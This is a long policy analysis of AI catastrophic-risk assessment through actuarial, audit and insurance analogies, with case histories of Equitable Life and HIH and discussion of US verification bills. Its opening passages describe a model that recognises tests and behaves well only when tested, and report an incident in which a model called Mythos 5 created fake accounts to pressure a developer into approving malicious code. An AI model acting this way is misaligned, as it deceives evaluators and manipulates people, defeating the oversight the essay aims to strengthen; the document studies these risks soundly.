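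The sample exam question about 300 clean trials shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 95% of trials as tests and behaves well in all of those. It then misbehaves in only 0.05% of trials and has an 86% chance of 300 clean trials, instead of about 5% if it recognised none. A clean result therefore rules out only real rates above about 20%, rather than above 1%, and the assessor can work out that limit only by knowing how often the model recognises a test.

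More realistic trials would help more than additional trials of the same kind. An assessor could replay records of real work, or check whether the model's behaviour changes when testers remove clues that it is being tested. Insurers similarly sometimes send investigators to check claims without warning.

### Adversaries and shared failures

Engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. But attackers can try repeatedly, and 1,000 attempts give them a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Their chance is higher if a single trick can defeat all three safeguards, because the failures are then no longer independent.

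Insurers already face human attackers in terrorism and cyber cover, but with AI, the system itself may find a way past safeguards. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. An assessor diagramming how a hacking exercise could go wrong would probably not have included that possibility.

Insurance also depends on losses not all happening at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10m in a year because an AI agent fails. Their combined losses average $100m a year. If the failures are independent, an insurer of all 1,000 needs about $190m to meet the one-in-200 standard. If every company uses the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still $100m, but the insurer needs $10bn. The insurer could not tell from years of ordinary claims which situation it was in, because in the second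 case 99 years out of 100 would pass with no claims.

A shared fault is a realistic worry because a few developers supply the models behind many products. Even without estimating a probability, an assessor can count how many customers depend on each model, and regulators could ask for that count now.

### Copying the Treasury's terrorism exercise

When people can't agree how likely a disaster is, they can still ask what it would cost. Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed in August 2026 that the US government do this for AI by copying an exercise the Treasury runs for terrorism.

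After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed a law that requires certain insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the annual "data call" that the Treasury began in 2016 to estimate what an attack could cost. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate their losses from it. Since 2017, insurers have had to take part unless they earn less than $10m from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90% respond.

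In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia. At about the same time, others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The office gives the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings it damages and the time the provider needs to restore service (up to 168 hours). Each insurer adds up property damage, lost business and disability claims, then works out how much it would pay and how much other insurers and the government would pay. A statistical firm collects the answers and passes anonymous totals to the Treasury. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240bn.

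For AI, officials would write a scenario in which a system causes or enables a disaster, and insurers would estimate the losses. The research organisation RAND has already run war games in which people lose control of an AI system, but such games don't normally end with a systematic estimate of the damage. The terrorism programme costs the government only $4m to $7m a year. Carpenter and colleagues also expect writing the scenarios to be useful in itself, because officials who have to describe a disaster in detail start to think about how to prevent it.

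They accept that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others, which would make its losses much harder to estimate than those from a bomb in one city. They reply that a biological weapon or a huge cyberattack does similar damage with or without AI, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. This is a good answer for disasters that leave most of the economy standing, but not for extinction, where an estimate of insured losses would be meaningless.

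Carpenter and colleagues also think that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The exercise they describe wouldn't do this, because the insurers estimate the losses from an event that officials have told them to assume. Their estimates would look equally solid whether the event had a one-in-a-million chance or a 5% chance. Somebody would still have to supply the probabilities to produce an exceedance curve.

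They also put some trust in the number of participants. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's of London. A large group averages out mistakes about particular buildings. But the participants all start from the same official assumptions, so if the cloud provider needed a month to recover instead of a week, all their answers would be too low.

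The biggest practical difficulty may be that insurers are already writing AI exclusions into their policies, as CSIS describes. An insurer with such exclusions could truthfully report that a catastrophe would cost it very little, while its customers bore the damage. The terrorism exercise largely avoids this problem because the law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. In an AI version, insurers would have to estimate the total damage to policyholders, including damage their policies don't cover.

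## When appointed actuaries failed and how oversight changed

Equitable Life, a British life insurer that grew out of James Dodson's calculations in the 1750s, closed to new customers in December 2000 because of a loss that its actuaries could estimate. In September 1998 its appointed actuary, Chris Headdon, told colleagues that guarantees in old pension policies might cost £1.5bn at worst, but he planned to reserve about £100m. A court ruling in July 2000 made the company liable for the larger sum.

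Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, investigated for the government, which published his *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004) that March. He concluded that Equitable was principally "the author of its own misfortunes", according to the ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates. But the law also required the company's managers to answer to a board, a regulator and an appointed actuary, and each missed chances to stop the damage.

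### A guarantee without a premium

From 1956 until the middle of 1988, Equitable sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, which fixed how much yearly income each pound of savings would buy at retirement. A guarantee of 10% on £100,000 is worth nothing if the market pays 12%, but adds £3,000 a year for life if the market pays 7%. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case* records that the company charged no extra premium for the guarantee. When interest rates rose in the 1970s, Equitable raised the guaranteed rate. The Corley Committee of Inquiry (2001), appointed by the actuarial profession, pointed out that some customers could also keep paying in on the guaranteed terms until they retired.

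Market rates first fell below the guaranteed rates in late 1993. Equitable then took the cost of the guarantee out of the customer's final bonus, a discretionary share of profits that it added at retirement. Headdon later gave directors the example of a £100,000 fund with £80,000 of guaranteed savings, £20,000 of final bonus and a guaranteed rate of 10%.

| Market rate | Yearly income from the whole fund at the market rate | What Equitable would pay | Yearly income from the whole fund at the guaranteed rate |
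|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 9% | £9,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 |
| 7.5% | £7,500 | £8,000 | £10,000 |

At a market rate of 9%, Equitable would cut the final bonus to £10,000. The guaranteed 10% rate then applied to £90,000 and produced £9,000, the same as a customer without a guarantee would get. The guarantee raised a customer's income only when cutting the entire bonus was not enough to offset it, as in the last row.

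The managers had a reasonable argument for this, since nobody had paid for the guarantee and any money spent on it would have to come out of other customers' bonuses. But Equitable had sent policyholders annual statements showing the full fund, and its sales illustrations had applied the guaranteed rate to all of it.

Most mutual insurers could have met the cost from profits kept from earlier generations of policyholders. Equitable had no such surplus because it paid each generation its full share, which made its bonuses look better than its rivals' and attracted customers. At professional meetings in 1989, some actuaries supported this approach and others criticized it.

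Equitable had £34bn of assets and met the minimum capital requirements. Its published accounts and returns to the regulator did not reveal its weakness, according to the Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body. The Victorian policy of "freedom with publicity" could do little here, because outsiders can't discipline a company over a weakness they can't see.

### One man in two jobs

Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982 and its chief executive in 1991, according to The Independent's *Penrose report 'deeply flawed', blasts former Equitable chief*. He held both jobs until he retired in 1997. An appointed actuary sometimes has to refuse what senior managers want, so for six years Ranson was responsible for checking his own decisions as chief executive.

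In late 1993 and early 1994 a junior actuary, Andrew Soundy, warned Ranson that cutting the bonus meant Equitable was "effectively reneging on its guarantees". In the worst case, he wrote, the company might have to change its practice and compensate people who had already retired. He suggested sharing the cost among everyone who held a guarantee.

Headdon, then in charge of valuation, replied that this would lower pensions and asked how it would affect surveys comparing Equitable with its competitors. Soundy met the two senior men but made no progress. He told the inquiry that they had all the financial information and that he was junior to them.

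The appointed actuary also failed in his duty to inform the board. Managers had settled on the bonus policy by about 1983, but the Equitable Life Inquiry found almost no sign that directors heard of it before December 1993. Most directors probably didn't know about it until the autumn of 1998. They relied on Ranson for actuarial information and had no independent way to discover what he left out.

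Policyholders also had to wait until 1996 for Equitable to disclose the adjustment. It had prepared an explanation to send out in the spring of 1994 but withheld it when market rates recovered, according to the Corley Committee of Inquiry.

Regulators had noticed the danger of one person holding both jobs and pressed Equitable to separate them, but Equitable refused. In *Equitable Life* (2008), Ann Abraham, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigated complaints against public bodies, found that the regulators had neutralised their own "whistle-blower" by letting the arrangement continue. She criticised them for never considering whether to use their legal powers to end it.

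The government replied in HM Treasury's *The Prudential Regulation of the Equitable Life Assurance Society* (2009) that no such powers existed. Parliament had barred a company's officers from auditing it but had never barred a chief executive from being its appointed actuary. Regulators could intervene to protect policyholders' reasonable expectations only if those were actually at risk, and no policyholder had objected to the dual role.

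The Treasury's reading of the law is plausible, but the lack of complaints proves little, because policyholders knew that Ranson had two jobs but not what he was keeping from the board.

Separating the jobs of appointed actuary and chief executive might not have been enough. Headdon was the appointed actuary but not chief executive, and in 1998 he defended the same policy and expected his staff to defend it without question. The Ombudsman could not establish that the dual role had by itself caused policyholders injustice.

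The Corley committee thought a second actuary reviewing the decisions from inside Equitable would probably have found them reasonable. An outsider might have asked why Equitable did things differently from other insurers, though the board might have accepted the answers. The committee still recommended external review, and said actuaries should resist holding both jobs.

Ranson rejected Penrose's findings and methods. Collins, Dewing and Russell argue more generally, in *Between Maxwell and Micawber*, that the Penrose report reads as a plain record of events but is a creative work that depends on choices about character and plot. That is a fair warning about a story with such an obvious central figure, but Soundy's memos were written at the time of the events and don't depend on how Penrose told the story.

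### What the government's actuaries knew

The regulator relied on the Government Actuary's Department (GAD) to examine insurers' returns. By the late 1990s, Equitable's returns ran to about 400 pages a year. GAD's actuaries doubted that Equitable could keep paying its bonuses without disappointing customers later, but they did not raise this with the company.

GAD did question the interest rates that Equitable used to value its liabilities in its returns for 1991 to 1993, but never settled the matter. The higher the rate, the less money an insurer appears to need now to cover a future payment. An insurer that owes £1,000 in twenty years needs £456 now if it expects to earn 4% a year, but only £312 if it expects 6%.

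HM Treasury accepts that both failures were maladministration but argues that they did no harm, because Equitable's rates complied with the regulations and the returns would have looked the same even if GAD had pressed harder. If so, the rules allowed a company to look stronger than it was, and a diligent supervisor could have done no more than object.

GAD also noticed that Equitable was cutting bonuses to pay for guarantees, but did not work out what this might lead to. How much GAD could learn about the guarantees from the company's returns is less clear. Penrose found that Equitable had failed to disclose their nature and extent properly. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman found that the company had fully disclosed them in earlier returns, which would mean that GAD already had the information on file.

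Ministers had asked for light regulation. Under the system Parliament set up in 1973, officials were to react to what they found in the returns, and the appointed actuary was to look after policyholders' expectations. Between 1991 and 1997, regulators therefore got most of their understanding of Equitable from Ranson.

### A reserve that depended on winning in court

Newspapers began reporting on the guarantees in 1998, and Headdon briefed the directors on 9 September. About 100,000 retirement annuity policies and 20,000 individual pension plans still carried guarantees, as did an unknown number of memberships in group schemes. The £100m reserve was based on the assumption that Equitable could lawfully cut the bonuses. If it couldn't, the cost would be up to £1.5bn.

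The largest uncertainty in the estimate was therefore a legal question, which actuaries could not resolve with mortality tables. If the directors had put the chance of losing in court at one in five, the expected cost would have been £380m (80% of £100m plus 20% of £1.5bn), almost four times the planned reserve. Even a reserve of £380m would have fallen more than £1.1bn short if they lost.

Equitable's barristers firmly supported the directors, but their written instructions had left out several reservations that the company's own solicitors had expressed. At one early consultation, counsel said the policy would be hard to defend if its purpose was to save money on expensive insurance policies. The company's representatives assured him that this was not its purpose.

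In late 1998 GAD finally intervened with some force, telling Equitable to reserve in full for the retirement annuity policies, whatever the company thought of its legal position. *Equitable Life Members*, a policyholders' page, quotes Penrose as calling GAD's approach in this period "persistently naïve", but the demand for full reserves was correct. If Equitable had met that demand with real money, the court ruling would have been much easier to survive.

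Equitable considered challenging the demand in court and then bought reinsurance, which let it report a stronger position. Headdon also wrote a side letter recording that the parties would cancel the contract if claims exceeded £100m. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over supervising insurers, did not know about the letter. Penrose wrote that the FSA would not have accepted the contract on the same terms if it had known about the letter.

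The FSA let Equitable take credit for £809m of this reinsurance in its returns for 1998, £1,098m for 1999 and £808m for 2000. The Ombudsman found that the arrangement "had no economic substance at all". Equitable was able to declare a bonus in March 1999, and failing to declare one would have warned the public. People who joined or paid in more money after that relied on misleading accounts of Equitable's financial strength.

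In January 1999 Equitable started a test case against one of its policyholders, Alan Hyman. It won in the High Court, which suggests its legal argument was respectable, and then lost in the Court of Appeal. On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords ruled that Equitable could not pay a smaller final bonus to policyholders who used their guarantees. The directors could still have reduced everyone's bonus, but policyholders without guarantees would then have subsidised those who had them.

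A £1.5bn liability was less than 5% of Equitable's funds, but the company could not absorb it because of the bonuses it had already paid. Penrose calculated that by the end of 2000 holders of matured policies had received £1.8bn more than their fair share, leaving the company with more liabilities than assets. Equitable tried to sell itself, found no buyer, closed to new business on 8 December 2000 and cut the value of policies the following July. Its new managers disputed Penrose's explanation of those cuts.

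More than a million policyholders lost an estimated £4bn or more, according to Out-Law News' *Government was wrong to reject Equitable Life findings, says Ombudsman*. In 2010 the government promised to compensate them for losses from regulatory failure, and UK Government's *The Equitable Life Payment Scheme design* (2011) set out the payment scheme. Taxpayers therefore covered part of a loss that began with a guarantee no one had paid for.

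### HIH and the missing margin

HIH, one of Australia's largest general insurers, went into provisional liquidation on 15 March 2001. Its liquidators estimated the shortfall at between A$3.6bn and A$5.3bn. Justice Neville Owen, who led a royal commission into the collapse, reported in April 2003 that the main cause was HIH's failure to set aside enough money for claims on policies it had already sold. He blamed mismanagement more than fraud.

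Australian law required life insurers, but not general insurers, to have an appointed actuary. HIH, a general insurer, hired an outside actuary anyway, but he had no statutory duty to the regulator, and the company could do as it liked with his figures.

HIH's accounts used a central estimate, the average of the possible outcomes, with no margin for caution. If an insurer's claims follow a bell curve with an average of A$1bn and a standard deviation of A$100m, a reserve of A$1bn will be too small half the time. Adding A$67m makes the reserve sufficient in three cases out of four.

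Parliament changed the law in 2001, before Owen had reported. From July 2002, general insurers had to obtain a written valuation from an actuary and hold reserves with at least a 75% chance of covering their claims. A margin of that size would not have saved HIH, because the estimates it would have been added to were also too low. The rule did specify how cautious reserves should be, which American modelling standards do not.

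HIH had made matters worse by taking over a rival, FAI, whose reserves were also badly inadequate. FAI had improved its reported results with reinsurance contracts that had side letters, much as Equitable did. At both companies, someone who read only the main contract would have counted on money the company was unlikely to receive. The power to demand any document doesn't help an actuary who doesn't know that a side letter exists.

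### What studies of reserves can show

Equitable and HIH are famous because they failed, so they are weak evidence of how well reserving usually works. Accounting researchers have tested this at American property and casualty insurers by comparing the reserve an insurer first reported with what it later estimated or paid for the same claims, usually about five years later. Using this method in 1992, Kathy Petroni found that financially weak insurers understated their reserves more than healthy ones did.

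In a 2001 study, Jennifer Gaver and Jeffrey Paterson found that weak insurers' tendency to reserve too little almost disappeared when the auditor and the actuary both came from the six largest accounting firms. In a second study, in 2004, they found signs that struggling insurers set low reserves partly to fail fewer of the regulators' numerical warning tests.

The 2001 result is encouraging but has more than one explanation. An actuary from a large accounting firm was an outsider with a reputation to protect, and probably had experienced colleagues to consult. The comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages, so it doesn't prove consultants are better than employees. Managers who meant to report honestly also had less reason to avoid a strict firm, and their reserves might have been accurate whoever signed the opinion.

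We can learn even less from these studies about rare disasters. Five years is long enough to judge most car accident claims, but American insurers spent decades paying for asbestos injuries under policies that had once looked harmless. Anyone who had checked Equitable's 1988 reserves against the next five years of payments would have found almost nothing wrong with its guarantees, which had cost the company very little for more than thirty years.

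A large sample doesn't solve this problem if every insurer has overlooked the same danger. If five hundred insurers had all ignored asbestos, their results would all have looked reassuring in the same year. The studies can usefully measure whether companies skew their estimates of familiar claims, but not whether anyone has thought of the unfamiliar ones.

### Dividing the role and opening up the profession

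The British reforms began by taking power away from the appointed actuary. The FSA made the board responsible for the main decisions about investments and bonuses in with-profits funds, whose policyholders share in the profits. It did this even though Penrose had described directors who lacked the skills to question their actuary.

At the end of 2004 the regulator split what remained of the appointed actuary's role at life insurers in two. One actuary advised the board on the company's liabilities and risks, and a with-profits actuary advised on the treatment of policyholders who shared in profits. Neither could also be the chief executive. The company's auditor also had to take advice from an independent reviewing actuary, which was close to the outside review the Corley committee had wanted.

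This arrangement makes it harder for one person to control all the information. But it also spreads responsibility, so each participant can assume that another has checked a doubtful figure. In April 2024 the profession relaxed one part of it by no longer requiring reviewing actuaries at life insurers to hold a practising certificate, according to the IFoA's *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025*. Instead, the IFoA published guidance for actuaries who advise auditors.

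The government also asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the profession. Penrose had written that "the profession resisted prescription" and that its guidance set no standards of performance. An appointed actuary could follow the guidance and still choose almost any method he could defend.

Morris reported in March 2005 that the profession had been too inward-looking, that its standards were often vague, and that its members' work received too little outside scrutiny. Until then actuaries had written their own technical rules, set their own exams and judged complaints against one another. Morris recommended having an independent body write the technical rules and putting the profession's other regulatory work under outside oversight.

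From 2006 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) did both. British actuaries still run their own exams and most of their discipline, but they no longer write the main technical standards by which others judge their models. If a chief executive asks for a more convenient method, an insurer's actuary can now point to an outside rule, which Soundy could not do in 1993.

### Where British regulation stands in 2026

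The FRC's authority over actuaries still rests on an agreement with the IFoA. A review that began in 2018 led to a plan to put that authority into law. IFoA's *The future of UK actuarial regulation* (2025) explains that the review followed several corporate collapses and concerns about the quality of British audits. Actuaries became part of the reform mainly because the FRC oversees them as well as auditors.

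The Treasury dropped the plan for actuaries in December 2025. Lord Currie, who chairs the IFoA's board, said the institute had not opposed the principle but worried about how a statute could define actuarial work. That is hard to do because a definition based on job title is easy to avoid, and one based on estimating future losses would include many people who aren't actuaries.

Soon afterwards, on 20 January, ministers scrapped the whole audit reform bill because of its cost to large companies, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026). Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms* reports that they also cited progress since 2018 and a shortage of parliamentary time. They still intend to give the FRC a basis in law when time allows.

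In November 2026 the Treasury confirmed that it would not introduce statutory regulation of actuaries. *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge* (Wraight, 2026) reports letters in which the Treasury asked the FRC to continue its oversight on a voluntary, contractual basis. *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform* (Professional Pensions, 2026) also reports the decision. The IFoA and the FRC are now updating their agreement.

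In practice the FRC may have nearly as much influence as it would under a statute, because the IFoA requires its members to follow the FRC's standards. But in a serious disagreement it would be weaker than a regulator with powers from Parliament, because imposing a rule the profession hates could lead the IFoA not to renew their contract.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also oversees insurers' actuaries, and its legal powers don't depend on that contract. The voluntary arrangement matters more for actuaries in roles that the state doesn't supervise directly.

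### How far discipline reaches

None of the main inquiries into Equitable ruled on whether its actuaries had broken their professional duties. Penrose left that question to the courts and to Ranson's "professional institute". The Corley committee had no power to accuse anyone, and the Ombudsman could investigate only public bodies.

In Britain the IFoA investigates most complaints against its members, and the FRC can take over cases that raise important public concerns. Disciplinary panels can reprimand, fine, suspend or expel an actuary. A revised disciplinary scheme came into force in August 2023, which the IFoA describes as more flexible and efficient. One aim of the scheme is to carry out full investigations only in cases that need them. Screening complaints faster saves money and spares actuaries from weak complaints, but it also gives the profession more discretion over which cases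 go further.

In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints against actuaries. It can dismiss a case, advise the actuary privately or recommend a penalty to the professional bodies the actuary belongs to. Only those bodies can reprimand, suspend or expel a member. The board also answers actuaries' questions in confidence, so it can help someone under pressure before they sign anything.

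Neither system treats a wrong estimate as an offence in itself. Both require actuaries to be competent, so a panel can punish careless work as well as dishonesty. But the complainant has to show that the actuary fell below accepted standards, for example by ignoring relevant data or hiding a change of method. If a competent actuary could have reached the same figure, the case will probably fail, even if the insurer later loses a lot of money.

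This rule is fair to unlucky actuaries, and without it few people would sign an opinion. It also makes discipline strongest where standards are precise, because proving that an actuary left out a required disclosure is much easier than proving that an assumption about future court rulings was unreasonable. In Equitable's case, professional guidance had left so much to the appointed actuary's judgement that a tribunal would have had few firm rules to apply.

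Complaints also tend to follow losses. An actuary who sets too low a reserve against an unlikely event will usually retire with a clean record, because the event usually doesn't happen. If Equitable had won its case against Hyman, few people outside the company would have had reason to ask about the £100m reserve or look for Soundy's memos.

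## Actuarial opinion and accounting audit compared for AI risk

Professional bodies can discipline a careless auditor more easily than an actuary who made a bad forecast. If an auditor signed a company's accounts without confirming that the cash was in the bank, the professional body can see that from the audit file, without having to decide what a sensible person would have predicted. Auditing AI developers is appealing largely for the same reason, since an auditor can check whether a developer ran a test even though nobody may ever learn whether its estimate of catastrophic risk was right.

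### Two opinions on one insurer

A typical American insurer needs both an audit opinion and a statement of actuarial opinion, and the two overlap at the reserve.

| | Audit opinion | Statement of actuarial opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's statements about its finances up to a past date | What the company still has to pay in claims |
| Criterion | Accounting rules | Whether the reserve is reasonable under actuarial standards and state insurance law |
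| Evidence | Contracts, invoices, bank confirmations and tests of internal controls | Past claims, projections and judgement |
| Conclusion | The accounts are fair in all material respects, or the auditor explains why not | The reserve is reasonable, too low or too high, with a comment on the risk of a material shortfall |
| Position | Outside firm | Employee or outside consultant |
| Who pays | The company | The company |
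| Duty to the regulator | Auditor tells the board of a material misstatement, and tells the commissioner if the insurer doesn't pass it on | Actuary prepares a confidential yearly summary and reports certain factual errors |
| How errors come to light | Exposed frauds, corrected accounts and inspections of audit files | Claims cost more or less than expected, often years later |

Auditors can't avoid testing estimates, because an insurer's reserve is an estimate and often the largest liability in its accounts. American audit rules give them three ways to do it. For the insurer with the $93m reserve, the auditor could check the managers' data and method, produce an independent estimate, or compare the reserve with what the insurer paid on those claims between the year end and the day the auditor signs the report. Few accountants can do the first two alone, so audit firms employ actuaries.

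Actuaries also depend on auditors. An appointed actuary checks that the claims data look reasonable but leaves auditors to trace them back to individual claim files. This division of labour may partly explain why, in the American studies, weak insurers' reserves were less skewed when the actuary and the auditor both came from the largest accounting firms.

Neither an actuarial opinion nor an audit opinion is quite suited to AI risk. At a property and casualty insurer, the appointed actuary mostly estimates the remaining cost of accidents that have already happened. An AI risk assessor would have to estimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened, which is closer to what an actuary does when setting a premium or using a catastrophe model.

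### A claim about mass-casualty attacks

Suppose a frontier developer announces that its new model adds little to the risk of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Its main evidence is a trial in which 200 people without laboratory training attempted a harmless task that needs skills similar to those needed for an attack. Half had the model and half had only the internet. Sixteen of the 100 with the model succeeded, as did 12 of the 100 without it. The developer's policy allows release if the gap is below ten percentage points, a safety committee approves, and a filter blocks dangerous questions about biology.

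An auditor could verify nearly all of this. They could count the participants' records and confirm that the developer tested the same version it released. They could compare computing logs and invoices with the list of published tests to see whether the developer left out one that went badly. Dated documents would show whether it chose the ten-point limit before or after seeing the results. The auditor could also send questions through each of the developer's products to check that the filter works. Anthropic took eleven months to discover a gap in one of its safeguards, and routine checks like this might have found it sooner.

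The auditor could then conclude that the developer ran the trial it described and followed its policy. But the policy might be poor. With only 200 participants, the four-point gap has a 95% confidence interval from about six points in favour of the internet group to 14 points in favour of the model group. The model might not help at all, or it might more than double a beginner's chance of success. The developer complied in either case, because its policy applies to the measured gap.

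An estimator has to work out what the gap means outside the trial. Suppose that without the model, an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people on average. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. If the model raises the chance of an attack by a third, as it raised the success rate in the trial, it adds about 33 deaths a year. If the chance without the model were 1 in 100, the same proportional increase would add about 333.

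The estimator cannot find the right starting figure by testing the model, because that figure depends on how many groups want to carry out such an attack, what else they would need and how often the police would stop them. The estimator also has to allow for attackers who spend months on the problem, have more training than the volunteers or find a way around the filter.

A careful estimator might report anything from one to 1,000 extra deaths a year, or decline to give a figure. Either way, a regulator would learn that "adds little" depends on an assumption about terrorists that the developer never stated. A careful auditor would leave "adds little" out of the opinion and report only on the trial, the policy and the filter.

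### The case for audit

Advocates of auditing can reply that a regulator is better off with a narrow conclusion it can trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A reader would know from the level how thoroughly the auditor had checked, which a probability alone doesn't show.

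Estimators need this work too. If the developer had quietly dropped 20 participants who did well with the model, every calculation based on the trial would be wrong, and an estimator who accepted the data without checking it wouldn't notice.

Auditors also have to come from outside the company, while an appointed actuary may be an employee. After Enron's collapse, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the firms' audit files. An AI audit law could copy both measures without waiting for better ways to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

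Another argument for auditing is that it avoids false precision. Once an assessor signs an estimate of 1 in 10,000, officials may treat it as a measurement, much as campaigners presented an illustrative figure of four billion deaths as an actuarial prediction. That danger is real, but an auditor who gives no number still has to judge how large the risk is. Two auditors could both certify a risk as "acceptable" when one was thinking of 1 in 100 and the other of 1 in a million, and readers couldn't tell that they disagreed.

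Accountants have pointed out how much audits depend on good records. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. In the biological case, a note written on the day of the committee's decision would be much better evidence than a summary prepared for the auditor six months later.

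Developers have begun to accept auditing in principle. OpenAI backs compulsory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so a developer could hire its auditor a month before the auditor has those standards to apply.

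### What verifiers would do under the bills

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give outside reviewers two different jobs. Large frontier developers would have to publish a risk management framework and undergo a yearly independent audit of whether they followed it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the IVO's task as an ongoing assessment of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

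The yearly audit is like an accountant's, but the IVO's task is closer to an actuary's. In the biological case, the yearly auditor would confirm that the developer applied its ten-point limit, while the IVO would have to decide whether ten points was a sensible limit. To do that, the IVO would have to estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it might kill, even if it didn't write down a number.

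The July bill would also make large developers report to the government catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. The company would have this duty whatever its verifier thought, much as an Australian insurer must disclose when it rejects its actuary's advice.

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. Revoking licences could work well for safeguards that users break every week, but it would do little about a verifier who underestimated the risk of a biological attack, because the mistake would probably be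 discovered only when an attack happened.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version still relies on IVOs, contains no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in force. Without a binding standard, much depends on which IVO is chosen and what risk it considers acceptable. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, also relies on IVOs but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Congress has passed none of the three proposals.

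State proposals differ mainly in what a developer gets for being certified. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed and which failed in 2026, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers that chose to be overseen by a private body could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused their models. Ball would have these bodies examine the whole company, because developers now update their models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date.

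Connecticut's pilot protects developers less than a shield like the one in SB 813 would. If terrorists used a certified model to kill thousands of people, victims' families could still sue the developer in Connecticut, though the certificate would count in the developer's favour. Under a shield like SB 813's, the families might have no claim.

### Who hires the assessor

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares verifiers that developers choose and pay to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could hire whichever agency gave the best rating, so agencies had a reason to be generous. A verifier that wants its contract renewed would be under similar pressure, and more competitors would increase that pressure.

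Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs' technical judgements. The main argument for using private verifiers, however, is that governments lack this expertise.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, an American company whose safety mark appears on billions of products and whose customers are the manufacturers it tests. Weil has a good answer to this. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but people who buy a toaster want a mark they can trust because they are usually the ones it could injure. An AI developer's customers have less reason to demand such a mark for biological risks, since a biological attack would mostly kill people who had never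 bought anything from the developer.

The same objection applies to appointed actuaries, though they can lose their qualification and have legal duties to the regulator, which may not be true of an IVO's employees.

A regulator could solve part of the problem by assigning verifiers and billing developers for their work. Washington State's insurance commissioner already has a similar power when an insurer's actuarial report is unacceptable. An assigned verifier would have no reason to please the developer, but would still lose nothing if the assessment turned out to be wrong.

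### Weil's alternative of compulsory insurance

Weil proposes that the government require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that charged too little would lose money on claims, and one that charged too much would lose customers. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to do the assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay claims. Weil thinks officials would then not have to judge which models are safe, although they would still need some idea of the danger to decide how much cover to require.

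Insurers have little data for pricing AI risk, but Weil points out that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. They can charge more when they have little evidence, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. Policies would cover the whole company for a year at a time. A major change, such as letting anyone download a model that the developer had kept on its own servers, would trigger a new assessment.

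*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers in the race to build advanced AI may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, since they spend less time and money on precautions. An insurance premium would make them pay now for a risk they would otherwise ignore.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are also legally liable for it. An insurer owes nothing on a claim that a court would dismiss. A state that shielded certified developers from lawsuits would therefore weaken any insurance requirement it passed later.

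The AI insurance market is still very small. CSIS found that specialist AI policies pay out at most $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300m of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5bn legal settlement from its own funds. Requiring billions of dollars of cover would probably force insurers to pool their money.

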